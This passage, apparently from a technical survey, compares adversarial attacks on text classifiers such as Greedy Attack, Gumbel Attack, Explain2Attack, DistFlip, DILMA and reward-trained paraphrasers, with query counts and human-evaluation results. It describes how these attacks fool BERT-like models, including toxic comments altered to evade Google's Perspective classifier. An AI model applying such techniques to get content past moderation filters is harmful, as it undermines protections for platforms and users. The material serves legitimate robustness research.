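| Greedy Attack, IMDB | 2.12 words | 89.0% | 84.4% | 4.6 |
| Saliency-FGSM, IMDB | 9.20 words | 89.0% | 80.7% | 8.3 |
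| Delete-1 Score, IMDB | 18.16 words | 89.0% | 77.1% | 11.9 |
| DeepWordBug, IMDB | 25.82 words | 89.0% | 81.6% | 7.4 |
| Gumbel Attack, IMDB | 2 words | 83.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Gumbel Attack, AG's News | 10 characters | 93.3% | 91.2% | 2.1 |

The first four rows come from one experiment. Each attack changed words in a random sample of reviews that the CNN had classified correctly, until the prediction flipped. Five workers then labelled each review as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral majority, or no majority, counted as an error. Yang and colleagues attribute Greedy Attack's good result to the small number of words it changes. That is plausible, but the number of changed words does not explain the other rows, since DeepWordBug changed the most words and misled readers less than Delete-1 Score or Saliency-FGSM.

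Gumbel Attack was tested separately because it needs a fixed number of changes, using 200 texts from each data set whose classification it had changed. Readers were already less accurate on the original versions of these reviews, at 83.3% compared with 89.0%, perhaps because a weak attack succeeds mainly on reviews that are already ambiguous. Changes to such reviews may also mislead human readers more easily, so the falls of 4.6 and 7.5 points in accuracy are not a fair measure of which attack is harder to notice.

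The 2018 test was better matched. Both attacks drew on the same dictionary, and the test used 200 texts per data set that both had flipped, with three workers per text. Human accuracy on IMDB fell by 10.5% with Greedy Attack and by 7.5% with Gumbel Attack, the reverse of the order in the later test. The difference is six reviews out of 200, which could easily be chance.

Greedy Attack's result improved from a fall of 10.5 to a fall of 4.6, while Gumbel Attack's stayed at 7.5. The main change to Greedy Attack between the two results was the rule that substitutes must have similar embeddings, although the sample and the labelling rules also changed. Readers' reactions probably depend more on which words an attack may use than on how it searches among them.

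Accounting for human errors barely changes the comparison of success rates. If each 2018 success rate is reduced by the share of readers' judgements that the attack made wrong, about 67% remains for Greedy Attack and 23% for Gumbel Attack. This assumes that the 200 shared reviews are typical of each attack's successes, which is less certain for Greedy Attack because it also flips many reviews that Gumbel Attack cannot.

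On AG's News, readers coped well with ten altered characters, probably because people can read through typing errors. Yang and colleagues did not run a human test on Yahoo! Answers. They explain in the preprint that the number of classes, and answers that fit several of them, would have made the results too variable. The human tests therefore omit the data set with the most conspicuous substitutions. A reader who sees "who is the current cup of south africa" might still guess that the question is about politics, but would certainly notice the change.

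### How fair the comparison was

The preprint gives the cleaner test of the two attacks because both chose from the same dictionary. The 2020 rule required Greedy Attack's substitutes to have similar embeddings, but it also let the attack use words outside the 500 most frequent, which Gumbel Attack could not. The printed examples include "unconvincing", "dazzling" and "clichd", a misspelling of "clichéd" that evidently occurs in the reviews. Rare words like these can be strong signals, so the apparent handicap of the embedding rule does not necessarily make Greedy Attack's lead more impressive.

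It is also unclear how strict the rule was. Yang and colleagues set the limit at a distance of 0.5 between GloVe embeddings, yet Greedy Attack replaced words with others that are not close in meaning, such as "band" with "cup", "patent" with "christians" and "and" with "clichd". They chose the limit after examining the distribution of distances over all pairs of words, so 0.5 may be a rescaled distance. Alternatively, they may not have applied the rule to every data set.

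Several of the competing methods were at a disadvantage by design. Delete-1 Score and Saliency can only remove evidence for the original class, while Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack can also add evidence for another class. Projected FGSM can add evidence but chooses positions at random. Saliency-FGSM is the most similar to the two-stage attacks, and it beat Gumbel Attack on one of the two word-level tasks.

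Gumbel Attack, unlike Greedy Attack, has networks to tune, and it may have had room for improvement. Yang and colleagues used the same network design, temperature and step size for all three victims, including the one that reads characters. They found that the Gumbel objective had high variance on IMDB but mention no repeated training runs. Another run, or a wider identifier for AG's News, might have changed Gumbel Attack's ranking against Delete-1 Score, but matching Greedy Attack would take a much larger improvement.

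### Later papers that took up the attacks

Later researchers paid more attention to Greedy Attack than to Gumbel Attack. In *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) used a version of Greedy Attack as a baseline for their own method, which optimises a separate Gumbel-softmax distribution for each input. They argue that greedy search narrows the options so much that it usually finds weak adversarial examples, and they report significantly better results for their method. They also object that search handles one training text at a time, which makes it awkward for adversarial training.

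Their baseline is probably not identical to the original. For an input with n features, d possible values for each and ε allowed changes, they give the cost of greedy search as proportional to

n · d + ε · d

The first term covers ranking the features, which Greedy Attack does by masking each one once. This takes n queries, while a baseline that tries every value at every position would take n · d. For a 400-word review with 500 candidates per word, that is 400 queries instead of 200,000. The baseline might rank the positions better, though, because it scores real substitutes instead of masks.

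*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) groups Greedy Attack with forward stepwise greedy search, which in each round combines every candidate feature with every subset of the features changed so far. Over five rounds, each remaining candidate goes through 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 combinations. Bao and colleagues rightly say that this takes a prohibitive amount of computation for large inputs, but the criticism does not apply to Greedy Attack, which ranks the positions once and whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of changes.

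Bao and colleagues' own attack, FEAT, uses the victim's gradient to shortlist features. It then treats choosing among them as a multi-armed bandit problem, where the reward is the rise in the victim's confidence in a wrong class. At each step it changes the feature with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the feature's average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried features. They report that FEAT used between a tenth and a third as much computation as the leading alternatives. Like Greedy Attack, it starts a new search for every input.

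No independent rerun of Gumbel Attack seems to have appeared, although Yang and colleagues released code for their main results with the preprint.

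## Learning only which words to attack

Gumbel Attack learns both which words to replace and what to replace them with. A hybrid attack trains a network only to rank the words, then uses greedy search to choose the substitutes. The search tests real words on the victim model and stops when the prediction flips, so the attacker doesn't have to fix the number of changes in advance. The hybrid can't save as many queries as Gumbel Attack, because it removes only the ranking queries, which are about a fifth of TextFooler's total against BERT on IMDB reviews.

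### How Explain2Attack ranks words

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, designed a hybrid for an attacker who has neither the victim's weights nor its training data. The attacker does have a labelled dataset of a similar kind, such as Yelp business reviews when the victim classifies film reviews. The design comes from L2X, the method for finding the words that explain a classifier's decision:

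1. A convolutional network, the selector, gives each word in a text a score.
2. A Gumbel-softmax layer uses the scores to draw k words.
3. A second network, the substitute classifier, sees only those words and predicts the text's label.
4. The gradient of the prediction error updates both networks.

The aim is to choose words X_S that share as much information as possible with the label Y. This mutual information is

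I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any words and H(Y | X_S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing it exactly is impractical, but any classifier q that predicts the label from the chosen words gives a lower bound:

I(X_S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y | X_S)]

H(Y) is fixed, so training raises the bound by making the label easier to predict. The labels come with the dataset, so the attacker trains without querying the victim.

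After training, the attacker discards the substitute classifier and the Gumbel-softmax layer. The selector's raw scores rank the words, and TextFooler's loop tries synonyms for them in that order. Ranking the words therefore takes one pass through the selector instead of one query per word.

The selector's training task differs from the attacker's. As in L2X, the selector learns to pick words that are enough to support the label, and these may not be all the words that an attack has to replace. Training also does little to make the selector rank the words outside the top k correctly. And a word can strongly indicate the label without having any synonym that would mislead the victim model.

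### Results against TextFooler

Hossam and colleagues compared Explain2Attack with TextFooler on three victim models. Amazon here means Amazon's film reviews, which average 100 words. Each pair of figures lists TextFooler first.

| Victim and dataset | After-attack accuracy | Queries per text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 11.88% / 11.32% | 980.5 / 873.5 | 18.7 / 22.0 |
| BERT, MR | 13.59% / 13.34% | 181.6 / 184.1 | 4.2 / 4.8 |
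| CNN, IMDB | 0.60% / 0.61% | 444.0 / 404.5 | 5.8 / 9.1 |
| CNN, MR | 1.50% / 1.31% | 112.8 / 108.7 | 2.3 / 2.8 |
| CNN, Amazon | 3.92% / 3.97% | 378.7 / 349.4 | 5.0 / 6.5 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.04% / 0.06% | 500.2 / 440.5 | 7.6 / 11.3 |
| LSTM, MR | 2.06% / 2.27% | 117.5 / 114.2 | 2.5 / 2.9 |
| LSTM, Amazon | 2.15% / 2.38% | 392.7 / 369.3 | 7.0 / 8.7 |

Explain2Attack and TextFooler were about equally strong, with after-attack accuracy never differing by more than 0.56 percentage points. On IMDB, Explain2Attack needed 11% fewer queries against BERT and 12% fewer against the LSTM. On the short MR reviews, it needed three or four fewer queries against the CNN and LSTM but slightly more against BERT. It changed more words than TextFooler in every setting.

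These figures may overstate how well Explain2Attack works, because Hossam and colleagues report results only for the substitute dataset that worked best against each victim model. For IMDB reviews, the best substitute was Yelp when attacking BERT and Amazon when attacking the LSTM. An attacker would have to guess which dataset to use, or use queries to find out.

### Why the saving is small

Against BERT, Explain2Attack used 107 fewer queries than TextFooler, only half of the roughly 215 it should save by not ranking the words in a 215-word review. TextFooler used 980.5 queries, about 215 for ranking and 765.5 for trying substitutes, or 41 for each word it changed. Explain2Attack used all of its 873.5 queries on substitutes, or 40 for each changed word. Its learned order required changing 3.3 more words, and the extra queries for those words used up the other half of the expected saving.

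In general,

queries saved ≈ d − c · Δw

where d is the length of the text, c is the number of queries per changed word, and Δw is the number of extra words changed. In the other seven settings, the two attacks' values of c also differ by no more than about 5. With c near 40, a learned ranking of a 215-word review still saves queries if it leads to five extra changes. In a 20-word review, half an extra change cancels the saving. Against BERT on MR, the learned order needed 0.6 extra changes.

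Even a ranking as good as TextFooler's that needed no queries would have saved only 22% of the queries against BERT on IMDB, though it would have saved 48% against the CNN. Trying fewer substitutes per word would help the learned ranking more. If c were 10, the 3.3 extra words would use 33 of the 215 queries saved, leaving 182. Hossam and colleagues suggest taking candidates from a pretrained language model, as BERT-Attack does, which would be a step in this direction.

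They also report queries per changed word, including the ranking queries, and treat a lower value as better. Against BERT on IMDB, this figure fell from 52.5 to 39.7. If Explain2Attack had made the same number of queries but changed only 18.7 words, the figure would have been 46.7, so more than half of the improvement came from changing more words, which makes an attack easier to notice. Against BERT on MR reviews, the figure improved from 43.5 to 38.6 even though Explain2Attack made more queries and changed more words.

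### Training on the victim's own outputs

A selector trained on dataset labels cannot learn what is peculiar to the victim. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, therefore replaced the labels with the victim's class probabilities. For a text x with chosen words x_S, the training minimises the average of

‖F_b(x_S) − F(x)‖²

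where F is the victim and F_b is the substitute classifier. The probabilities carry more information than labels, because they distinguish a review that the victim finds 60% positive from one that it finds 99% positive.

They tried this with the victim's outputs on the substitute dataset, and separately with its outputs on 5,000 of the 25,000 texts in the target's own test set. These are the average queries per attacked text:

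| Victim and dataset | Trained on dataset labels | Trained on outputs for substitute texts | Trained on outputs for test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 402.5 | 345.6 | 382.6 |
| CNN, Amazon | 351.7 | 337.8 | 352.2 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 440.2 | 652.7 | 444.4 |
| LSTM, Amazon | 368.7 | 336.0 | 357.2 |

Outputs for substitute texts reduced the number of queries by between 4% and 14% in three settings. In the fourth, which used Amazon reviews, the number rose by almost half, to well above the 500.2 that TextFooler needed in the earlier paper. Hossam and colleagues do not explain this increase or report repeated training runs, so the cause could be one bad run or a problem with the dataset.

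The LSTM's after-attack accuracy rose only from 0.05% to 0.08%. When the ranking is poor, TextFooler's loop tries more words until the prediction flips. After-attack accuracy is therefore a weak test of a ranking, at least when the attacker has no limit on queries or changes.

Training now takes queries as well. With one query for each of the 5,000 test texts, the break-even point against the original selector for the CNN on IMDB is

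N = 5,000 / (402.5 − 382.6) ≈ 251 texts

For the LSTM on Amazon, the break-even point is about 435 texts. In the other two settings, the new selector needed slightly more queries per text than the original, so it never makes up for its training queries. Compared with TextFooler's 2020 query counts, the new selector breaks even after about 80 to 190 texts, but the original selector already beat TextFooler in these settings without any training queries.

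Labelling a whole substitute dataset can take far more queries. If the attacker queried the victim once for each of the 560,000 Yelp training reviews, it would have to attack about 9,800 IMDB texts to make up for those queries, at a saving of 56.9 queries per text for the CNN. With the 25,000 IMDB training reviews as the substitute, it would have to attack about 1,800 Amazon texts for the CNN and 760 for the LSTM.

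The results with test texts are also hard to interpret because the published formula compares the substitute classifier's output on one text with the victim's output on a different text. If the pairs were random, the substitute classifier could do no better than predict the same average probabilities every time, and the selector would learn nothing about which words are important. Hossam and colleagues don't describe any way of matching the texts. They found that using more than 15,000 test texts rarely improved the results.

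### Learning from past queries

An attacker working through many texts builds up a record of which substitutions succeeded. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* trains a logistic regression on this record to rank words. Training therefore takes no extra queries, but the model gives each word the same coefficient in every context.

The method also narrows the choice of synonyms. It finds the substitution that has lowered the victim's confidence most and records the direction from the old word to the new one in embedding space. For the next word, it tries only the synonyms that lie in the most similar direction, about 30 out of 100. Tests on BERT with IMDB separate the two ideas:

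| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| With learned ranking | 12.1% | 8.7% | 430 |
| With narrowed synonyms | 11.2% | 4.2% | 829 |
| With both | 13.4% | 6.1% | 404 |

The learned ranking saved 704 queries, over three times the roughly 215 that TextFooler uses for ranking, so it must have reduced the number of queries in the substitution stage too, even though it changed more words. This may be because TextFooler uses queries on words it then leaves unchanged because none of their synonyms lowers the victim's confidence. A ranking based on real substitutions can learn to put such words last, while Explain2Attack's selector gets no information about synonyms. The experiment does not count these wasted queries, so this explanation is a guess.

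With greedy search, the full method reduced queries by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 on the three datasets, below the range of 3 to 30 claimed in the abstract. Factors of 20 and above came from the genetic algorithm, which ran with a population of about 5, compared with 60 in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues. The smaller population probably accounts for much of that difference.

### How good the learned rankings are

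*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) tests more directly whether word importance learned on one dataset carries over to another. It takes word scores from an attention network, which learns a weight for each word while learning to classify texts. The attacks on IMDB classifiers used a network trained on Yelp, and the attacks on Yelp classifiers used one trained on IMDB.

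They then multiplied each weight by a score from the victim model. For each word, they made one version of the text per synonym and grouped the versions with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar sentences in the same group. They queried the victim with one version from each group and used the largest drop in its confidence as the word's score.

Against BERT on IMDB, with WordNet synonyms, ranking words by the attention weights alone gave a success rate of 94.0% and changed 9.3% of words, compared with 90.5% and 13.3% for a random order, so the weights evidently carried over useful information. Adding the victim's scores raised the success rate to 96.4%, cut the changes to 7.5% of words and reduced the total number of queries from 851 to 563. The scores required extra queries for ranking, but they saved more queries than that in the substitution stage.

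This combined ranking also compared better with TextFooler than Explain2Attack did. Using TextFooler's synonyms, it reduced the number of queries to BERT on IMDB from 1,130 to 750 and the share of words changed from 9.0% to 6.9%, while the success rate fell only from 98.8% to 98.4%.

Attention may not be the best source of scores. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, compared ways of ranking words as part of a detector for adversarial texts. They took texts that attacks had altered and checked how high each method ranked the altered words. Gradient attribution, which scores a word by the size of the loss gradient at its embedding, did best. On Yelp reviews with the RoBERTa classifier, its top 20 words included more than 80% of the altered ones when the attack had changed six words or fewer. Attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers of the network,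 found less than 40% in the most heavily altered texts.

However, an attacker has to rank words before changing the text, and the best words to attack may not be the ones that stand out afterwards. Yoo and colleagues ranked words in unaltered texts by the victim model's gradient, with mixed results. Against BERT on Yelp, with the strictly filtered embedding candidates, ranking by gradient succeeded 33.2% of the time and took 55 queries, while ranking by deletion succeeded 33.7% of the time and took 189. With the wider HowNet candidates, ranking by gradient succeeded only 77.6% of the time, compared with 91.9% for deletion. Both gradient tests also needed the model's weights, so a black-box attacker would have to use those of a substitute model.

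Differences between victims limit how well any substitute can do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TF-Attack*, computed importance scores for the same sentences on several models. A few words scored much higher than the rest with BERT, while the scores were nearly level with LLaMA, a large language model. Their attack uses ChatGPT to sort a text's words into five levels of importance in a single call, then replaces the words within each level in parallel. It ran more than ten times as fast as BERT-Attack on average. The attack also adds typos, extra words and paraphrases, so its success rates do not measure the quality of ChatGPT's ranking alone.

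### Newer ways to save ranking queries

Several later attacks also use a model other than the victim to decide which words to attack first. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses one substitute model and ranks words higher if replacing them makes the least likely class more probable. *SEP-Attack* uses several substitute models and updates the importance scores as the text changes, which a fixed selector cannot do. In the hard-label setting, *LimeAttack* (2023) masks random words, records the victim's labels and fits a small linear model to them. It fits a new model for every text, so each text requires new training queries.

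Attackers can also shorten the ranking step without training anything. The method in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal hurts the prediction more, and repeats until one word is left. This takes about 2 · log₂(n) queries to find the first word in a text of n words, or 16 for a 215-word review. But it can miss an influential word if the rest of that word's half has little effect.

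*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* combines this kind of splitting with word-by-word tests once the remaining part is short. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, splitting IMDB reviews by sentence first took an average of 362 queries, 15% fewer than the 425 for ordinary greedy ranking, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%. The paper's headline reduction of about 25% is relative to BinarySelect. Against Llama 3, the same setting increased the average from 430 queries to 454.

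On 20-word film reviews, splitting by words instead of sentences reduced the average number of queries against DistilBERT from 50 to 38 without lowering the success rate. Explain2Attack saved almost nothing on reviews of that length. One likely reason for the difference is that WordNet provides fewer synonyms to try for each word, so ranking accounts for a larger share of the queries.

Some trained attackers still rank words by deletion. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) queries the victim model to choose which words to attack and trains a network to propose the substitutes, reversing the division of labour in Explain2Attack.

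## Attack generators trained by imitation, fine-tuning or reward

Gumbel Attack learns from gradients that pass back from the victim model through blends of words. An attacker can also train a network to copy the choices of a search, fine-tune a language model until its output fools a classifier, or reward a network for producing real texts that lower the victim's confidence. Many of these attacks change single characters or whole phrases instead of words, so their results are harder to compare with those of word substitution.

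### Copying a greedy search

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DistFlip to copy how HotFlip alters toxic comments one character at a time. HotFlip's beam search keeps the 5 or 10 best altered comments at each step. A slower version, HotFlip+, also tests many of the shortlisted changes on the classifier, because HotFlip's gradient estimates can be wrong.

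Training DistFlip takes four steps:

1. Train a source classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, 9.5% of them toxic.
2. Run HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training data until the classifier's probability of "toxic" is below 0.15.
3. Split each attack into single changes. The comment before the change is the input, and the position and new character are the correct answer.
4. Train the network to predict that answer by minimising

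−log P(position) − log P(new character at that position)

The network reads the comment in both directions and gives each position a probability of being changed, along with a probability for each of 96 characters. During an attack, it makes the most likely change and then runs again on the result.

Training DistFlip involves no relaxation gap, because the gradient passes only through its output probabilities and the classifier never processes a blend of characters. The attacker needs gradients from the source classifier to run HotFlip, but not from the final target.

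The disadvantage is that training doesn't reward DistFlip for finding a better change than HotFlip did. The imitation term in the 2018 version of Gumbel Attack gave the perturber a score for every candidate word, but DistFlip learns only which change HotFlip made. Training therefore counts a nearly equal alternative as a mistake, and DistFlip copies any errors in HotFlip's estimates.

All the attacks continued until the prediction changed, so a weaker attack shows up as more changed characters:

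| Attack | Characters changed | Without the hardest 15% of comments | Time per comment, relative to DistFlip+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| DistFlip, copying a beam of 5 | 8.6 | 2.30 | 1.7 |
| DistFlip, copying a beam of 10 | 7.5 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
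| DistFlip+, copying HotFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |

The hardest comments mostly consist of repeated profanities. Gil and colleagues report that DistFlip+ was 19 to 39 times as fast as the searches with beams of 5 and 10. It was 108 times as fast as HotFlip+, the search it learned to imitate, but changed 58% more characters. It still needed far fewer changes than HotFlip with a beam of 1, so it kept some of the benefit of a wide search.

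The speed-up leaves out the time needed to create the training examples. DistFlip takes 12 milliseconds per change, which puts HotFlip+ at about 2 seconds. At that speed, the 46,000 examples for DistFlip+ would take about 93,000 seconds, or 26 hours. The fairest alternative is the beam of 5, which changes about as many characters and takes 1.18 seconds per comment, compared with 0.06 for DistFlip+. The break-even point is therefore

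N ≈ 93,000 / (1.18 − 0.06) ≈ 83,000 comments

even before adding the time to train the network.

Gil and colleagues also tested DistFlip+ on Google's Perspective API, a deployed toxicity classifier. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own source classifier no longer classified them as toxic, then submitted the results to Perspective. Their average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic", which requires a score above 0.7. The 42% includes comments relabeled "uncertain", which have scores between 0.3 and 0.7. For example, changing "die" to "dke" in "to be driven away and die" lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.32.

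In a separate test, the changes made little difference to human annotators, who rated 89.8% of the original toxic comments as toxic and 87.6% of those altered by the DistFlip version trained to imitate HotFlip with a beam of 5. Gil and colleagues do not report how well HotFlip's own examples fooled Perspective, so it is unclear how much effectiveness the attack lost in imitating HotFlip and how much in transferring to Perspective.

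### Adjusting a language model for each text

DILMA (Differentiable Language Model Attack) fine-tunes a masked language model like BERT until its predicted words fool a classifier, so it needs no search attack to imitate. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues first tested it on texts, bank transactions and health records in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020). They presented a second version in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021).

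The attacker has no access to the victim's gradients, so it trains a substitute classifier on similar data. The attack minimises

L = β(1 − D)² − log(1 − C)

where C is the substitute's probability for the true class, D is the estimated number of word edits between the original and the new text, and β sets the weight of the edit term. That term is smallest when D is 1, so it favours changing exactly one word. An exact edit count has no useful gradient, and Fursov and colleagues therefore trained another network to estimate it from about two million pairs of texts.

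For each text, the attack repeats these steps:

1. The language model outputs a probability for every word at every position.
2. A straight-through Gumbel-softmax draw turns the probabilities into a real text.
3. The substitute classifier and the edit network score the text.
4. The gradient of L updates the last layers of the language model.
5. The updated model produces several candidate texts.

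The attacker picks the candidate with the fewest edits among those that fool the substitute. DILMA finds it without querying the victim model, so the attack depends entirely on transfer.

DILMA is only partly amortised. The attacker trains the language model, the substitute and the edit network once, but the updates in step 4 restart from the pretrained weights for each text. Each text requires repeated forward and backward passes, whereas Gumbel Attack makes one forward pass through each of its two networks.

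Fursov and colleagues compared the methods by their average score over all texts. A text scores 0 if the victim's prediction stays the same and 1 divided by the number of edits if it changes, so fewer edits give a higher score. The table lists this average first and the victim's accuracy after the attack second. The victim is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and the substitute is an LSTM trained on half the data. DSTC contains requests to a dialogue system, SST-2 contains phrases from film reviews, and Rotten Tomatoes contains short film reviews.

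| Attack | AG's News | DSTC | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 95% | – / 89% | – / 94% | – / 89% |
| PWWS | 0.018 / 93% | 0.142 / 74% | 0.156 / 78% | 0.102 / 79% |
| SamplingFool | 0.015 / 89% | 0.218 / 64% | 0.137 / 72% | 0.040 / 82% |
| DILMA, classifier term only | 0.023 / 82% | 0.237 / 57% | 0.190 / 57% | 0.045 / 77% |
| DILMA with edit term | 0.022 / 86% | 0.241 / 58% | 0.208 / 53% | 0.052 / 76% |

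DILMA lowered accuracy more than the greedy search PWWS on all four datasets. Its edit-weighted score was higher than that of PWWS on SST-2 but only about half as high on Rotten Tomatoes. SamplingFool also lowered accuracy more than PWWS on SST-2 and AG's News, but its edit-weighted score was lower on both.

The number of edits explains the difference. On Rotten Tomatoes, DILMA without the edit term lowered accuracy by 12 points, so it changed at least 12% of the predictions. If each success had taken one edit, its score would have been at least 0.12. Its actual score was 0.045, so a typical success took at least 0.12 / 0.045 ≈ 2.7 edits. PWWS lowered accuracy by 10 points and scored 0.102, which is consistent with about one edit per success.

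Extra edits are more likely to change the meaning. DILMA turned "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy", for which positive would be the correct label. In a test with SST-2 texts, people chose the correct label about 70% of the time for each attack, including HotFlip. Since HotFlip lowered the victim's accuracy by only two points, the 70% may mostly be due to the difficulty of labelling short phrases.

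SamplingFool is DILMA without steps 3 and 4. It draws random texts from the pretrained language model without trying to fool a particular classifier. On DSTC it still achieved 92% of the score of DILMA without the edit term, and it lowered accuracy by 25 points, compared with 32 for that version. Most of the damage on DSTC came from the language model's ordinary substitutions. The gradient updates contributed more on SST-2, where they lowered accuracy from 72% to 57%.

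PWWS was unusually weak in these tests, changing the prediction for only about 11% of the correctly classified Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Yoo and colleagues reported a 58.2% success rate for PWWS ranking against BERT on the same dataset. Fursov and colleagues may have limited PWWS to about one edit, or run it against the substitute model and transferred the results, but they do not describe how they configured it. They also tuned DILMA's settings to maximise the edit-weighted score. Their results therefore do not show that DILMA would beat a greedy search with normal access to the victim model.

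After RoBERTa was trained on 5,000 adversarial examples, DILMA's score fell less than that of PWWS on some datasets. On SST-2, the score of DILMA with the edit term fell from 0.208 to 0.172, while that of PWWS fell from 0.156 to 0.068. But on AG's News, DILMA's score fell more, from 0.022 to 0.004, compared with 0.018 to 0.011 for PWWS.

### Generating texts from nothing

A generator can also write adversarial examples without starting from an original text. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress texts into short vectors and reconstruct them. After training, the attacker draws a random vector, chooses a class such as "negative" and decodes the two into a new review, so the number of attacks does not depend on how many labelled reviews the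 attacker has.

The generator trains on three signals. The first rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards a wrong prediction by the victim, a convolutional network that receives Gumbel-softmax blends of words. The third comes from discriminators, one for each class, that learn to distinguish generated texts from real ones. The generator has to produce, for example, a review that resembles real negative reviews but that the victim classifies as positive.

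Ren and colleagues report that their generator attacks sentiment classifiers with a higher success rate than existing methods and produces text faster. The generator trains on blends of words but outputs real words, so it has the same relaxation gap as Gumbel Attack. It also needs the victim's gradients during training. Because there is no original text, we cannot count edits to check whether the meaning has been preserved. A success is valid only if readers agree that the text belongs to the class the attacker chose.

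Fursov and colleagues tried to include this generator in their 2020 comparison but could not find settings that reproduced its reported performance.

### Rewards for real texts

Reward-trained attackers use the score-function estimator, which needs only the victim's outputs on real texts. The reward need not be differentiable, so it can include a grammar checker or an exact edit count without the approximations that DILMA needs.

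Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained a generator that writes both words and single characters. They first taught it to paraphrase and misspell, using 5 million pairs of texts. They then rewarded each output with

R = R_A + 0.5 · R_S + 0.25 · R_L

where R_A is 1 minus the victim's probability for the true class, R_S measures similarity of meaning, and R_L measures similarity of spelling. To reduce the variance, they subtracted the reward for the generator's own most likely output. A random variation therefore gained probability only if it did better than what the generator would normally write.

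Reward training roughly doubled the fall in accuracy that the generator caused. On IMDB, the generator reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.95% to 18.5%, a relative fall of 79%, compared with 38% before reward training. DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, caused a fall of 69%. On AG's News, the relative falls were 72% after reward training, 34% before it and 66% for DeepWordBug. When people labelled 100 successful examples, 94.6% of their labels matched the original class. But Vijayaraghavan and Roy included no greedy search over synonyms and did not count queries, so their results can't be used to judge whether a trained generator beats word substitution.

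*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison. For each text, its attacker keeps a list of probabilities for the word positions and, for each position, a list for its substitutes. The probabilities in each list start out equal. The attacker draws a set of replacements, queries the victim model after each one, and raises the probability of choices that lower the model's confidence in the true class. If no replacement flips the prediction, it draws again.

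Despite the paper's title, this version optimises its attack afresh for every text, with no trained attack network. Zang and colleagues also tried starting from a pretrained attacker, but found the improvement marginal compared with the extra time.

They gave their attacker the same candidate words as each rival, and allowed every attack to change up to 25% of the words. The limit was 1,000 queries per text, or 300 for the commercial service. These are the average numbers of queries when the victim returns confidence scores:

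| Victim and dataset | PWWS | Reward-based, same candidates | Particle swarm | Reward-based, same candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 101 | 93 | 178 | 81 |
| XLNet, AG's News | 173 | 153 | 212 | 93 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 86 | 47 | 72 | 39 |
| Microsoft API, SST-2 | 100 | 58 | 65 | 54 |

ALBERT and XLNet are pretrained transformers, and MNLI is a task like SNLI with texts from more varied sources. The reward-based attacker used 9% fewer queries than greedy PWWS on SST-2 and 11% fewer on AG's News, but over 40% fewer in the other two tests. Zang and colleagues also report higher success rates for it in every test. However, PWWS uses many queries for a greedy search, far more than ranking by deletion in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues.

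Pretraining matters more when the victim returns only a label. Every failure then earns the same reward of −1, so the attacker can't tell a near miss from a useless change. For this setting, Zang and colleagues pretrained a network that picks positions and a table of probabilities for each word's substitutes. They trained both against a BERT classifier whose scores they could see. The attacker starts from these and keeps learning on each new text. Against ALBERT, it needed 51 queries per text, compared with 159 for a particle swarm attack that received only success or failure. The comparison did not include a greedy attack.

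Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a fully amortised attacker. They started with a T5 language model already trained to paraphrase and rewarded it for lowering the victim's confidence. A paraphrase received no reward unless it was acceptable English, stayed close to the original in meaning and length, did not contradict it, and did not add a linking phrase such as "however". They also penalised the model for drifting from its original paraphrasing.

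For each new text, the attacker writes 48 paraphrases and checks them all on the victim. Roth and colleagues applied the same rules to rival attacks:

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes: success | Queries | Financial news: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| IGA, a genetic algorithm | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
| Most expensive search | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
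| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

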